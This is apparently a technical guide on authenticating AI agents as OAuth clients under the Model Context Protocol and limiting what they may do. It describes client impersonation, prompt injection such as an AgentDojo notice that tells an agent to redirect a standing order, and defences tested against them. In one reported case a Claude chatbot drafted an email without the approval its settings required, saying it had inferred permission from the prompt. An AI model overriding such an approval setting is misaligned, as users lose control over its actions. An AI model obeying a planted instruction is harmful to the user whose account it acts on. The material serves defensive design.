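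The server uses `kid` to find the right public key at the assistant's `jwks_uri` and verifies the signature, accepting only algorithms on its own list. It checks that the JWT hasn't expired and that the identifier belongs to the client it issued the code to. It also checks that `aud` contains only its own issuer identifier.

*Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) introduced the strict audience check to fix a flaw that three researchers at the University of Stuttgart found. Previously, clients could use the address of the server's token endpoint as the audience. A client reads that address from the server's metadata and has no direct way to validate it. A dishonest server could therefore list the token endpoint of invoices.example as its own, and list an address under its control for another endpoint where clients authenticate.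 The assistant would sign a JWT that was valid at invoices.example and send it to the attacker, who could then pose as the assistant at invoices.example. The issuer identifier is safer because OAuth requires clients to validate it when they fetch the metadata.

The IESG, the group that approves IETF standards, has approved the fix, and by May 2026 it was in the queue for publication. Vendors can adopt it without waiting for the services because, according to Jones and colleagues, an updated client works with old servers. They add that a strict server may reject an old client.

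With the signature, someone who steals an authorization code or refresh token can't use it without the assistant's key. For a client that acts without a user and so has no redirect, the key is the main evidence of its identity. Without a key, as Parecki points out, the client's metadata is still self-asserted, even though the server fetched it from a URL. Signing is optional in Model Context Protocol, but draft 03 of CIMD advises every client that can keep a private key to sign.

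### Phone apps and desktop programs

A program on the user's device can't safely contain the vendor's private key, so the redirect matters more. On iOS and Android, an app can claim an HTTPS address such as `https://assistant.example/app-callback`. The phone opens that address in the app after confirming that the app and the domain belong together. This mostly prevents other apps from intercepting the code, but Parecki (2022) warned in *App Integrity Attestations as OAuth Client Authentication* that it doesn't stop one app from impersonating another. For example, a rogue app can show the login page inside its own window and read the redirect address, including the code, before the phone acts on it.

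Desktop programs can receive the redirect only on localhost, where any program on the machine can listen. Carleton and Parecki describe an attack that exploits this. A malicious program on Ana's laptop starts a login, using the genuine metadata address of a well-known desktop assistant as its `client_id`. It listens on a localhost port and gives that port in the redirect URI. The server fetches the assistant's metadata file, Ana sees the assistant's name and approves, and her browser delivers the code to the malicious program. PKCE doesn't help, because the malicious program started the flow itself.

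Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to clearly display the redirect URI's hostname, and recommends an extra warning for clients that have only localhost redirects. These measures are weak because the genuine program also redirects to localhost, so Ana sees the same hostname and warning either way.

The attack doesn't work against Ana's hosted assistant as long as its file lists only the HTTPS callback. If the vendor releases a desktop version and adds `http://127.0.0.1/callback` to the same file, a malicious program can use the hosted assistant's identifier to receive codes, and only the signature requirement prevents it from redeeming them. If the vendor also adds `none` to the authentication methods, so that the desktop version can log in without a key, servers that don't support signatures will accept the malicious program.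 The vendor should publish a separate file for the desktop version.

Attackers have already impersonated a desktop client on a large scale. In 2025, they phoned companies and persuaded people to authorize a fake copy of Data Loader, a desktop program for moving data in and out of Salesforce. Oasis Security's *Maliciously impersonating a Salesforce App* reports that several high-profile companies, including Chanel, had confirmed breaches by early August. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *OAuth trust abuse in Salesforce Data Loader impersonation campaigns*, the attackers reused the genuine program's client identifier and got tokens without triggering a new approval prompt for the app. Push Security's *Client-side app spoofing* lists such spoofing as a known technique and notes that attackers can extract the client secret that some desktop programs include in their code.

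The Model Context Protocol maintainers divide impersonation into three tiers by its cost to the attacker and the defender:

| Attack | What the attacker has to do | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a malicious callback under another client's name | Get the user to click a link and consent | Restrict domains and warn about unknown ones, which is fairly easy |
| Impersonating a client on localhost | Also get the user to run a malicious program | Require proof from the vendor's backend, which takes more work |
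| Getting a trusted authority to sign a malicious program | Defeat the authority's certification process | Rely on attestation by the operating system, which is still future work |

On desktops, attackers can still use localhost, so they don't yet face the third tier's obstacles. Even a stronger check on OAuth clients would block only one of the ways a malicious program could get Ana's invoices, because once she runs the program, it can often read her files and browser cookies.

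### Vouching for a copy of a program

For localhost impersonation, the maintainers proposed signed software statements, with which a vendor vouches for its own program. The process has five steps:

1. The vendor publishes a set of public keys.
2. The program has Ana log in to her account with the vendor.
3. The vendor's backend issues a short-lived signed JWT that attests to the program's identity.
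4. The program includes this JWT in the OAuth flow with invoices.example.
5. The authorization server verifies the JWT with the vendor's public keys.

An attacker would have to break into the backend or get through the vendor's login. The login may be the easier target, because it checks who Ana is but not which program she is using. A malicious program that persuades her to log in might also get a statement. Carleton and Parecki concede that an attacker could relay requests to the genuine vendor's signing service.

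Parecki's more basic objection is that the DCR standard includes a `software_statement` field but doesn't explain how to create a statement, what to put in it or how to manage the keys. Anyone who wants to use the field has to define all of this and then persuade every app developer and authorization server operator to adopt it. The proposal that brought CIMD into MCP also discusses combining DCR with software statements, and describes that combination as more complex.

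CIMD allows a vendor to put a software statement in the metadata file. The statement can support the vendor's claims about its product, but it can't show that the copy on Ana's laptop is genuine, because the metadata file is public and the server fetches it for any program that presents the file's address, including a malicious one.

As an alternative, Parecki recommends attestation-based client authentication, which can use the `jwks_uri` that many implementations already support. *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes how a vendor's backend can certify a single installed copy of its app. Suppose Ana uses the assistant's phone app. The app generates a key pair and gathers evidence that it is genuine, for example from Apple's DeviceCheck or Google's Play Integrity. It sends the public key and the evidence to the backend, which checks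 them and returns an attestation, a signed JWT containing the client identifier, the times of issue and expiry, and the app's public key.

The app then uses its own private key to sign a second JWT addressed to invoices.example. If the server has supplied a random challenge, the app includes it to show that the JWT is new. The authorization server checks that a trusted backend signed the attestation and that the key inside it verifies the second JWT. It also checks that both are recent and that the client identifier matches the request. Someone who copies the attestation can't use it without the app's private key. By default, the server ties any refresh token to the same key.

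Attestation also protects Ana's privacy, because the vendor's backend signs nothing that names the service she uses. With `private_key_jwt`, the backend would sign a JWT that names invoices.example, so the vendor would learn that she uses it.

Looker and colleagues don't specify how the app proves itself to the backend or how the authorization server comes to trust the backend. They caution that an attestation is only as trustworthy as the party that issued it. With CIMD, the server can get the backend's public keys from the vendor's metadata file, so its trust again depends on the domain. The draft also allows an app with no backend to attest to itself, but this shows at most that the server is dealing with the same copy of the app as before.

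The OAuth working group has reached consensus on the October 2026 draft, which is waiting for a write-up before it goes to the IESG. Mobile operating systems can already supply the evidence, but Parecki wrote in July 2026 that desktop platforms offer neither attestation nor claimed HTTPS redirects. In their 2025 slides, Parecki and Smith suggest that employers could install a credential on the machines they manage, or that desktop operating system makers could be persuaded to add attestation. MCP already allows a server to require attestation for localhost clients, but doing so now would exclude most desktop programs.

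A desktop program can use DPoP, which ties tokens to a key the program generates, so a stolen token is harder to use elsewhere. An impostor can generate a key too, so DPoP doesn't identify the program. A vendor with a hosted backend can avoid the problem by making the backend the OAuth client for its desktop users. The redirect then goes to an HTTPS address and the backend can sign, but the tokens are stored on the vendor's servers instead of Ana's laptop.

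### When to allow, warn or refuse

MCP lets authorization servers set policies by domain but doesn't prescribe one. Carleton and Parecki distinguish open servers, which accept any HTTPS client identifier, from protected servers, which accept only trusted domains or particular clients.

A server can also extend trust to a new client gradually. In Parecki and Smith's slides, the client's first user sees a bright red consent page that shows only the domain, and the redirect must go to a matching domain. The server drops the large warning after about 10 users have approved the client, shows the client's name after about 100, and shows its logo after about 1,000. It links to the client's website only after a manual review. Parecki and Smith also suggest checking whether the domain resembles a popular one, asking for consent again if the domain's registration records change, and setting lower rate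 limits for new clients. Draft 03 gives a simpler example, in which the first 100 users see an extra warning.

User counts are easy to manipulate. An attacker who opens ten accounts at invoices.example can remove the large warning from his own client, while an honest client may never reach 100 users at a small service. Counts also don't prevent localhost impersonation, because the program on Ana's laptop may be a fake even if a thousand people have approved the genuine desktop assistant.

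For an open server, a reasonable policy based on this evidence would look like this:

| Domain history | Redirect | Key | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, or in use for a long time without complaints | HTTPS, same domain as the file | Valid signature | Allow |
| Reviewed, or in use for a long time without complaints | HTTPS, same domain as the file | None declared | Allow, but require a signature for riskier access |
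| Reviewed, or in use for a long time without complaints | HTTPS, different domain | Any | Warn until someone confirms that the vendor controls both domains |
| New | HTTPS, same domain as the file | Valid signature or none declared | Warn and show only the hostname |
| New | HTTPS, different domain | Any | Refuse until someone has reviewed the client |
| Any acceptable history | Localhost | Attestation from a trusted backend | Follow the rows for HTTPS on the same domain |
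| Reviewed, or in use for a long time without complaints | Localhost | None | Warn every time |
| New | Localhost | None | Warn strongly, or refuse if the data is sensitive |
| Blocked, or a close imitation of a known domain | Any | Any | Refuse |
| Any | Any | Declared, but the signature is missing or invalid | Refuse |

A new domain gets a warning even if its signature is valid, because the key belongs to the domain's owner, who is still unknown to the service. Ana is the first person to connect assistant.example to invoices.example, so she sees a warning even though the client is honest. The service could avoid this by reviewing the vendor first, but that would cause a delay.

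A protected server with a strict allowlist refuses unknown clients. Server operators are likely to add large vendors, whose domains they recognize. But the developer of a small assistant has to approach each service separately, which brings back much of the work that CIMD was meant to remove. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own domain may be its only user, so operators have little reason to review it.

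Attestation is harder for open-source desktop programs. Anyone may modify and compile them, so there may be no single genuine version to attest to, and a volunteer project may have no backend to do the attesting. A server that requires every redirect to be on the same domain as the metadata file excludes localhost clients. Parecki and Smith recommend an exemption for developers whose metadata files the server hosts. But the server is supposed to mark these clients clearly and trust them less, so the exemption is more useful for testing than for attracting users.

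A more useful approach for self-hosted agents, from the 2025 slides, is to associate a new client with the user who authorizes it instead of trying to identify its developer. The service could then accept an unknown agent only for Ana's account, with a warning and a low rate limit. If she runs the agent herself, she is also responsible for it.

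## Deciding what the agent may do

Suppose invoices.example has checked the client and accepts that the request comes from assistant.example. The authorization server still has to decide how much access the token should grant. So far the assistant has asked only for `invoices.read`. If Ana also wants it to send one invoice, it needs something like `invoices.write`, which would also let it send any number of invoices she doesn't want sent.

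*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between operators and operations. An operator is a function, such as "transfer", and an operation is that function with its arguments, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. OAuth scopes cover operators. That was tolerable for a fixed application, because its developer wrote the code that fills in the arguments, and a service could review the application before approving it. With an agent, a language model picks both the function and the arguments during the task, partly based on text it has just read.

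That text may contain an attacker's instructions, a technique called prompt injection. In one task from AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks for agent security, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent should change standing order 7 to 1,200, but an instruction planted in the notice tells it to redirect standing order 6, which pays for Spotify, to the attacker's account. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that both actions call the same function with different arguments.

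A valid token doesn't help the bank tell a call the user asked for from one the user didn't. The token is genuine, belongs to the right client, and includes permission to change standing orders. PKCE and client signatures don't help either, because both calls come from the user's assistant. The bank or the assistant's vendor has to limit what a valid token can do, or compare each call with what the user asked for.

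### Smaller scopes, and more when needed

invoices.example could split `invoices.write` into `drafts.write`, `invoices.send` and `invoices.delete`. This is cheap, works with any OAuth server, and rules out whole kinds of action. But a scope still doesn't limit how many invoices the assistant sends, or to whom. A service could invent scopes such as `transfer_up_to_500`, but the number of combinations grows with every argument. Some values also don't exist yet when the user consents. Sharma and colleagues give the example of paying "a quarter of my Citi balance".

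Even with ordinary scopes, it isn't always clear which grant is the smallest. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, at least two different grants were sufficient and couldn't be reduced further, and neither was contained in the other. For Google, the figure was about 3%. For example, to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use a scope that covers 286 functions, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that covers 565 functions across more services. The better choice depends on whether the user worries more about damage or disclosure. Xu had no record of the tasks that real agents perform, so these rates describe only the published tables.

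Xu also had six frontier models choose among grants. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a grant that couldn't be reduced further. But in 22% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, such as the number of write operations. Human developers also request too much access. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found that many third-party apps for Microsoft 365 request access to a whole organization's data, such as its entire user directory.

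When a server doesn't specify which scopes are needed, a general-purpose assistant requests every scope on the server's published list. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that the server name the necessary scopes when it rejects the first request. The published list is supposed to contain only the scopes for basic functions. If a service lists all its scopes there and doesn't specify which are needed, every new assistant will request full access.

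With a short list, the assistant can ask for more later, in what MCP calls step-up authorization. Suppose Ana's assistant has only `invoices.read` and tries to send an invoice. The server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="invoices.read invoices.send",
    resource_metadata="https://invoices.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
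```

The assistant sends Ana back to the authorization server with the longer list of scopes, then retries the call. MCP recommends that servers include the relevant existing scopes, so that the new token doesn't lose them.

Step-up keeps a misled agent from sending anything until Ana agrees. But the request contains only the scope `invoices.send`, not the specific invoice, and the assistant keeps the permission after sending the invoice. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a scenario in which a server gets write access to code repositories for a new feature and keeps it after the developers retire the feature. The step-up flow only adds scopes, so the service or the client needs a separate rule for removing them.

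### Tokens that work at one service

MCP clients have to name the server they want a token for, using the `resource` parameter that Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig define in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*:

```
resource=https%3A%2F%2Finvoices.example%2Fmcp
```

The authorization server should then restrict the token to that address. A client can list several addresses, but the token carries every requested scope at every listed service, and any of those services could use it at the others. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage one address per token. A client that needs both a calendar and a contacts service can get a single grant for both and exchange it for two separate tokens. If one server hosts many companies, the address should include the part that identifies the company. Otherwise, a token for one company may work on another's data.

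Authorization servers don't have to restrict a token to the service address the client requests, and OAuth has no standard way for the client to find out whether they did. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the server confirm the address when it issues the token. Even a correctly restricted token doesn't stop prompt injection at the intended service. An assistant that follows a planted instruction to send a thousand invoices can still send them through invoices.example, because the token is valid there.

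### Amounts, recipients and deadlines

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets a client specify details that scopes leave out. The client sends them in a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds one or more JSON objects. In the main example, the object describes a payment of 123.50 euros to Merchant A. The authorization server uses these details to ask the user for consent, and enforces them together with the resource server.

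The standard defines five optional common fields, for locations, actions, types of data, a particular resource, and levels of privilege. An object requests every combination of the values in its fields. If it lists reading and writing as actions and contacts and photos as types of data, it includes permission to write contacts. A client that wants to read contacts and write only photos therefore has to send two objects.

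Each service defines everything else for itself, including any field for a spending limit or a deadline. The authorization server must reject types and fields it doesn't recognize, so an assistant can't guess them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that services publish machine-readable descriptions of their types, along with a standard error for requests with too little detail. There is also no general way to decide whether one structured request is broader than another. For example, the server can't easily rank permission to pay any supplier 200 euros against permission to pay a particular supplier 500 euros, so each type needs its own comparison code.

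Sharma and colleagues object to the requirement that every value be concrete when the user consents. A task whose later amounts depend on earlier results would still need a new approval at each step.

To enforce a total budget, the service has to keep a running total of what has been spent. If it only compares each payment separately with a limit of 200 euros, a misled agent can make fifty payments of 199. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who wants one item and an assistant that delegates the purchase to two agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system checks the remaining budget and reserves part of it in a single step, before either agent buys anything.

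Timeouts cause a similar problem, because the service may have completed a payment even though the agent received no reply. An ordinary program retries with the same identifier, so the service can recognize the duplicate. An agent may instead split the payment or switch to a different function, and the identifiers then don't match. If the service keeps the original amount reserved until it knows whether that request succeeded, the second attempt can't push spending over the allowed total.

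The permission itself also has to expire, since a refresh token lets the assistant replace an expired access token. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from removing authority once the agent no longer needs it. A system can authorize every call correctly and still leave a payment permission from last month active.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, puts the limits on an agent's purchases in signed documents called mandates. If the user is present, she signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. The agent can't change the terms without invalidating the signature, and the merchant can check them without relying on the agent's account of what she wanted. Mandates don't cover reading or drafting. If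 the intent is loose, such as "running shoes under 200 euros", a misleading product page can still influence which pair the agent buys.

### Three grants for Ana's assistant

The scope names and the payment type below are inventions of invoices.example, which in this example also pays suppliers. The widest request is the shortest:

```
scope=account.full
resource=https://invoices.example/mcp
```

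With this grant, a misled agent can do whatever the service allows Ana to do through its interface. It could send a thousand invoices, replace her bank details so that customers pay the attacker, delete records, or empty a linked account through supplier payments. If the interface lets her add users, the agent could also create an account for the attacker that still works after she revokes the assistant's access.

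For most bookkeeping, the assistant only needs to read invoices and prepare drafts:

```
scope=invoices.read drafts.write
resource=https://invoices.example/mcp
```

The agent now can't send or pay invoices. It can still read every invoice and pass the contents to an attacker through another tool that invoices.example doesn't control, such as Ana's email. It can also fill her account with useless drafts, or put the wrong bank details in a draft that she later sends without checking. This limit works only if the service requires a separate permission for sending.

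For a payment, the client uses a structured request with a deadline one hour away:

```json
[{
  "type": "https://invoices.example/types/supplier-payment",
  "locations": ["https://invoices.example/mcp"],
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "creditorName": "Nordpapier",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
  "maximumTotal": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "200.00" },
  "maximumPayments": 1,
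  "expiresAt": "2026-12-06T13:00:00Z"
}]
```

A misled agent with this grant can at most pay Nordpapier 200 euros when Ana owed 120, or pay an invoice she has already settled. If it also has `invoices.read`, it can still leak the invoices.

The narrow grant can still authorize the wrong payment, because the assistant writes the request. If the assistant copied the bank account from a forged invoice, the service will allow a payment to the attacker unless Ana notices the wrong IBAN on the consent page. The service could reduce this risk by accepting only suppliers whose bank details Ana has saved herself, through a page the assistant can't use.

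### Checking each call

A grant can't anticipate every argument, so many researchers have turned to checks at the moment of the call. Zhou and Zhang's survey, from November 2026, covers methods for writing policies, limiting delegation, checking actions and tracking data. They warn that a system can lose restrictions between these stages. In their example, a user allows an assistant to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential and lets the assistant write to Bob. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require

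$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq \llbracket P \rrbracket$$

where $P$ is the policy the user approved, $M(P)$ the credentials and rules that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}$ the effects they allow. The function $\alpha$ translates those effects into the policy's terms. In words, everything the system lets the agent do must be something the user approved.

Many agents don't check whether a particular tool call is authorized. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. These frameworks let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default they don't check authorization for each call.

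*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the user's task and writes a policy, for example that the agent may post to Slack only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary code then compares each call with the policy and blocks anything that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the policy. A solver, a program for logical problems, determines whether a change would permit any new calls. If it would, someone has to approve it, so a planted instruction can't silently widen the policy. Other changes take effect automatically.

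On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup approved every proposed policy expansion. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the 39.9% figure is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed against current agents. Most failures on a second benchmark involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

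Progent runs on the vendor's side, so invoices.example can't tell whether it is in use. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma et al.) proposes PAuth, a system in which each service does the checking. The user approves the text of the task, and every service receives a signed copy. A language model at the service translates the text into a small program, and ordinary code uses that program to derive the calls the service should expect. If the user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, Chase expects an amount equal to that balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't make one up. With a balance of $400, a payment of $100 to Citi goes through, while a payment of $101 triggers a question to the user.

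Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, and it blocked all 634 calls. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to be fully specific, PAuth let all 100 run without interruption. With the original wording, 71 ran without interruption and 29 required the user's approval. Ordinary use is probably closer to the second result, because people often write vaguely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt may lead to a broader permission than the user intended. PAuth also requires every service to run a language model, which cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests, and it shows each service the text of the whole task.

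### What five systems allowed and refused

A low attack success rate can be misleading, because the agent may simply never have attempted the harmful call. In the Ajar tests, Sharma and colleagues therefore asked five systems directly about calls that AgentDojo's tasks didn't need. They measured leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of the unneeded calls that the system allowed}}{\text{total weight of all the unneeded calls}}$$

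Weights range from 1 for an unneeded read or draft to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. The results below are for the configurations in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or judged the calls.

| System | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which predicts the user's decision | 8.1% | 96.1% | 8.8% | −11.3 points |
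| CaMeL, which tracks where data came from | 9.0% | 70.0% | 41.5% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 22.7% | 0 points |
| AC4A, which writes one policy per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | 30.9% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's Auto mode, which judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | 1.3–2.5%, on a smaller set | −3.4 points |

For comparison, a list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, leaked 35.5%. A list with the exact correct arguments leaked 0.2%, but only someone who already knows the solution can write it.

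Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, yet agents completed 87.6% of the tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. A tighter policy therefore doesn't have to mean fewer completed tasks. The first four systems can't be ranked by leakage, because their confidence intervals overlap and repeated runs gave different results. Progent's leakage falls to 3.4% if one counts its decisions at every step, because its policy narrows as the task proceeds.

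The rent task shows some of the mistakes behind these numbers. Progent and AC4A allowed the correct change to 1,200, but also a change to 0.01. CaMeL refused both. Permission Assistant allowed the correct amount and refused the wrong ones. AgentDojo's own grading confirmed only 27% of the labels that marked calls as needed or unneeded, and the researchers' rules determined the rest. The tests also didn't include PAuth, so they provide no independent comparison for its perfect score on its own benchmark.

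### Whether narrow permissions are worth the cost

One could argue that such precise permissions do more harm than good. Each service has to design its own permission types, and each assistant has to learn them. Users get more approval requests and may start accepting them without reading. Models are also getting better at ignoring planted instructions. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), no attack on two current models succeeded in a banking test, even without any added defence. A strict list of allowed payments blocked seven calls that the attacker wanted, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the models completed from 100% to 80%, a net loss in this test.

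The test had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition and used one known type of attack. An attacker who finds a better one can use whatever permissions the agent still has. Progent's result in the Ajar tests also shows that legitimate work need not be lost. Still, the objection is strong against fine-grained permissions for everything. If invoices.example asked Ana to approve each invoice the assistant reads, she would gain little, because the assistant needs most of them.

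The case is better for actions Ana can't undo. The list in *aiAuthZ* reduced the score because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which looks to the bank much like a payment to an attacker. Asking Ana about such a payment takes her a few seconds, while a wrong transfer may be impossible to recover. A sensible design for invoices.example would use ordinary scopes for reading and drafting, and a structured permission with a recipient, a total and a deadline whenever the assistant moves money.

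## Asking the user

A permission with a recipient and a spending limit protects Ana only if she checks what she approves. In the last example, she approves the forged bank account unless she notices the wrong IBAN.

The consent page has to tell Ana which client is asking, what it may do, where the access goes and how long it lasts. Consent also has to come from the account holder, so invoices.example has her log in before it shows her the request. A login isn't enough if the account belongs to her employer.

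### The consent page, line by line

Suppose the assistant requests the bookkeeping grant, with which it can read invoices and write drafts. Nobody at invoices.example has reviewed the vendor, so the page might look like this:

```
invoices.example                   Signed in as ana@studio.example

An application at  assistant.example  wants to use your account.
It calls itself "Assistant". We have not reviewed it.

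It will be able to
   - read all your invoices, including old ones
   - create and change drafts

It will not be able to send, delete or pay invoices.

After you decide, we will send you back to  assistant.example
Access ends on 6 March 2027, or earlier if you remove it.

                  [ Cancel ]        [ Allow ]
```

The server has checked some of this information and copied the rest from the client's metadata file. The table shows which is which, along with the rules in Parecki and Smith's CIMD draft and in the Model Context Protocol.

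| Item | Status | Rule for the authorization server |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname of the client identifier | Verified, because the server fetched the file from there | CIMD advises showing it |
| Host of the redirect URI | Verified, because it matches an entry in the file | MCP requires showing it clearly, and advises an extra warning if the client has only localhost redirects |
| Client's name | Asserted by the client | CIMD lets the server omit it, add a warning, or show it only for reviewed clients |
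| Logo | Asserted by the client | As for the name, but a server that shows a logo must check the image and serve its own copy |
| Links to the client's website, privacy policy and terms | Asserted by the client | CIMD lets the server omit them |

The example page puts the hostname first and the client's name in quotation marks, because any client can call itself "Assistant". The page has no logo, since nobody has reviewed one. When a server does show a logo, serving its own copy keeps the client from tracking people through their browsers' requests for the image.

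The two hostnames on Ana's page are the same. If they differed, she would need to see both, because the second one receives the authorization code.

The assistant chose the permission scopes, but invoices.example wrote their descriptions and enforces them, so Ana can trust that "read all your invoices" accurately describes the access she would grant. In a payment request, the assistant also supplies the values. The name "Nordpapier" and the IBAN beside it are unverified until the service matches them with a supplier Ana has saved, so the page should mark an unknown account as new, just as it marks an unreviewed client.

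### Approving single actions

The consent page covers the connection. When the assistant is later about to send a particular invoice, Ana may get a second kind of prompt, to approve that action alone. It usually appears in the assistant's own interface, with buttons such as "Allow once" and "Always allow". MCP requires the application around the client to get the user's consent before calling a tool, but *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol can't enforce this. The service receives the call and the token, and neither shows whether a person approved the call.

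A prompt shown by the client therefore can't protect Ana against that client. The token works whether or not she approved the action, so a dishonest assistant can skip the prompt, describe one invoice and send another, or record an approval she never gave.

Even a reputable client may not ask the user for approval when its settings suggest that it will. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The researchers set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. Its request to the tool carried the label `approvalRequired: false`. When they asked why, the chatbot answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool completely. A draft does little harm, and the product may have changed since,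 but the email service had no way to detect whether the user had approved the request.

Client-side prompts are more useful when the client is honest but an attacker has misled its language model. Ordinary code must then control the prompt so that the model can't answer it. For payments, invoices.example can also hold the payment until Ana confirms the recipient and amount on the site's own page. This works against a dishonest hosted assistant, but an agent that controls Ana's browser could click the confirmation button itself.

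"Always allow" is also a problem because it usually applies to a tool whatever arguments the tool is called with. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user permits a file search to find prices in a sales folder, and the same permission later covers a search of the user's whole home directory. Their system, ConLeash, lets users limit a permission, for example to one folder, and asks again when a call crosses that boundary. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary. In a small test with 16 people, participants gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them in this way, and 15 preferred ConLeash to the usual buttons. ConLeash runs on the client's side, so it too depends on an honest client.

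### Do people read consent pages?

*My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* (Egelman, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment with Facebook Connect, a login that lets a website request data from the user's Facebook profile. Egelman varied how trustworthy the websites were, how much data they requested and how the dialog looked. None of this had an observable effect, probably because participants didn't read the dialogs. Yet 88% broadly understood what data the sites would collect, and 15% refused to use the login because of privacy concerns. Participants knew such dialogs from earlier use, so they understood in general what they were agreeing to but missed the differences between sites. For Ana, the differences matter most, since a dishonest client's page may differ from an honest one's only in the hostname.

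The wording also affects what people understand. For *Cognitive Disconnect*, Robinson and Bonneau (2014) showed Facebook's dialogs to about 600 online workers, who ticked what they thought a site could do after they clicked "okay". They recognized permissions to read data 79.7% of the time, but permissions to write only 25.9%. Facebook listed read permissions separately but combined eight write permissions into a phrase such as "post to Facebook for you". Only 9% realized that this included adding and changing photos. When the site was Flickr, a photo-sharing service, 22% did, so people were partly guessing from the kind of site. Robinson and Bonneau warn that the two kinds of permission may differ in other ways. Still, their results are a good reason for invoices.example to list "send invoices" separately and avoid a phrase like "manage your invoices".

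Two surveys are more encouraging. In *OAuthHub* (2026), between 91% and 97% of respondents understood that ordinary OAuth permissions would give Zoom, Uber and Notability full access to the relevant personal data, and over 40% were more likely to deny such requests. Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023), in *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, asked 200 people to choose a login method for one of four websites, then showed them what data each method would release. People first chose mainly out of habit and convenience, but many then switched to a more private method. Both surveys drew people's attention to the permissions, so they show that people can understand a clear request when they look at it. This is compatible with Egelman's finding that they usually don't look.

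People also forget what they approved. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, used a browser extension to show 214 Google users the services connected to their accounts. Of the 143 who had at least one third-party app, 33% couldn't recall authorizing at least one of the apps they were asked about, and 49% hadn't known that at least one could access their account data. A few trusted an app because the request came through Google, and one assumed it "must be okay since it partnered with Google". Ana could likewise take a page on invoices.example as an endorsement, so the sentence "We have not reviewed it" is worth including.

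### What happens when an agent asks all day

Ana sees a consent page when she connects a service, but an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode replaces most of the approval prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a classifier, a model that judges each action.

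The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

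Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that number alone proves little. Among sessions that a safety system had already flagged, the company also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it covers only flagged sessions and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

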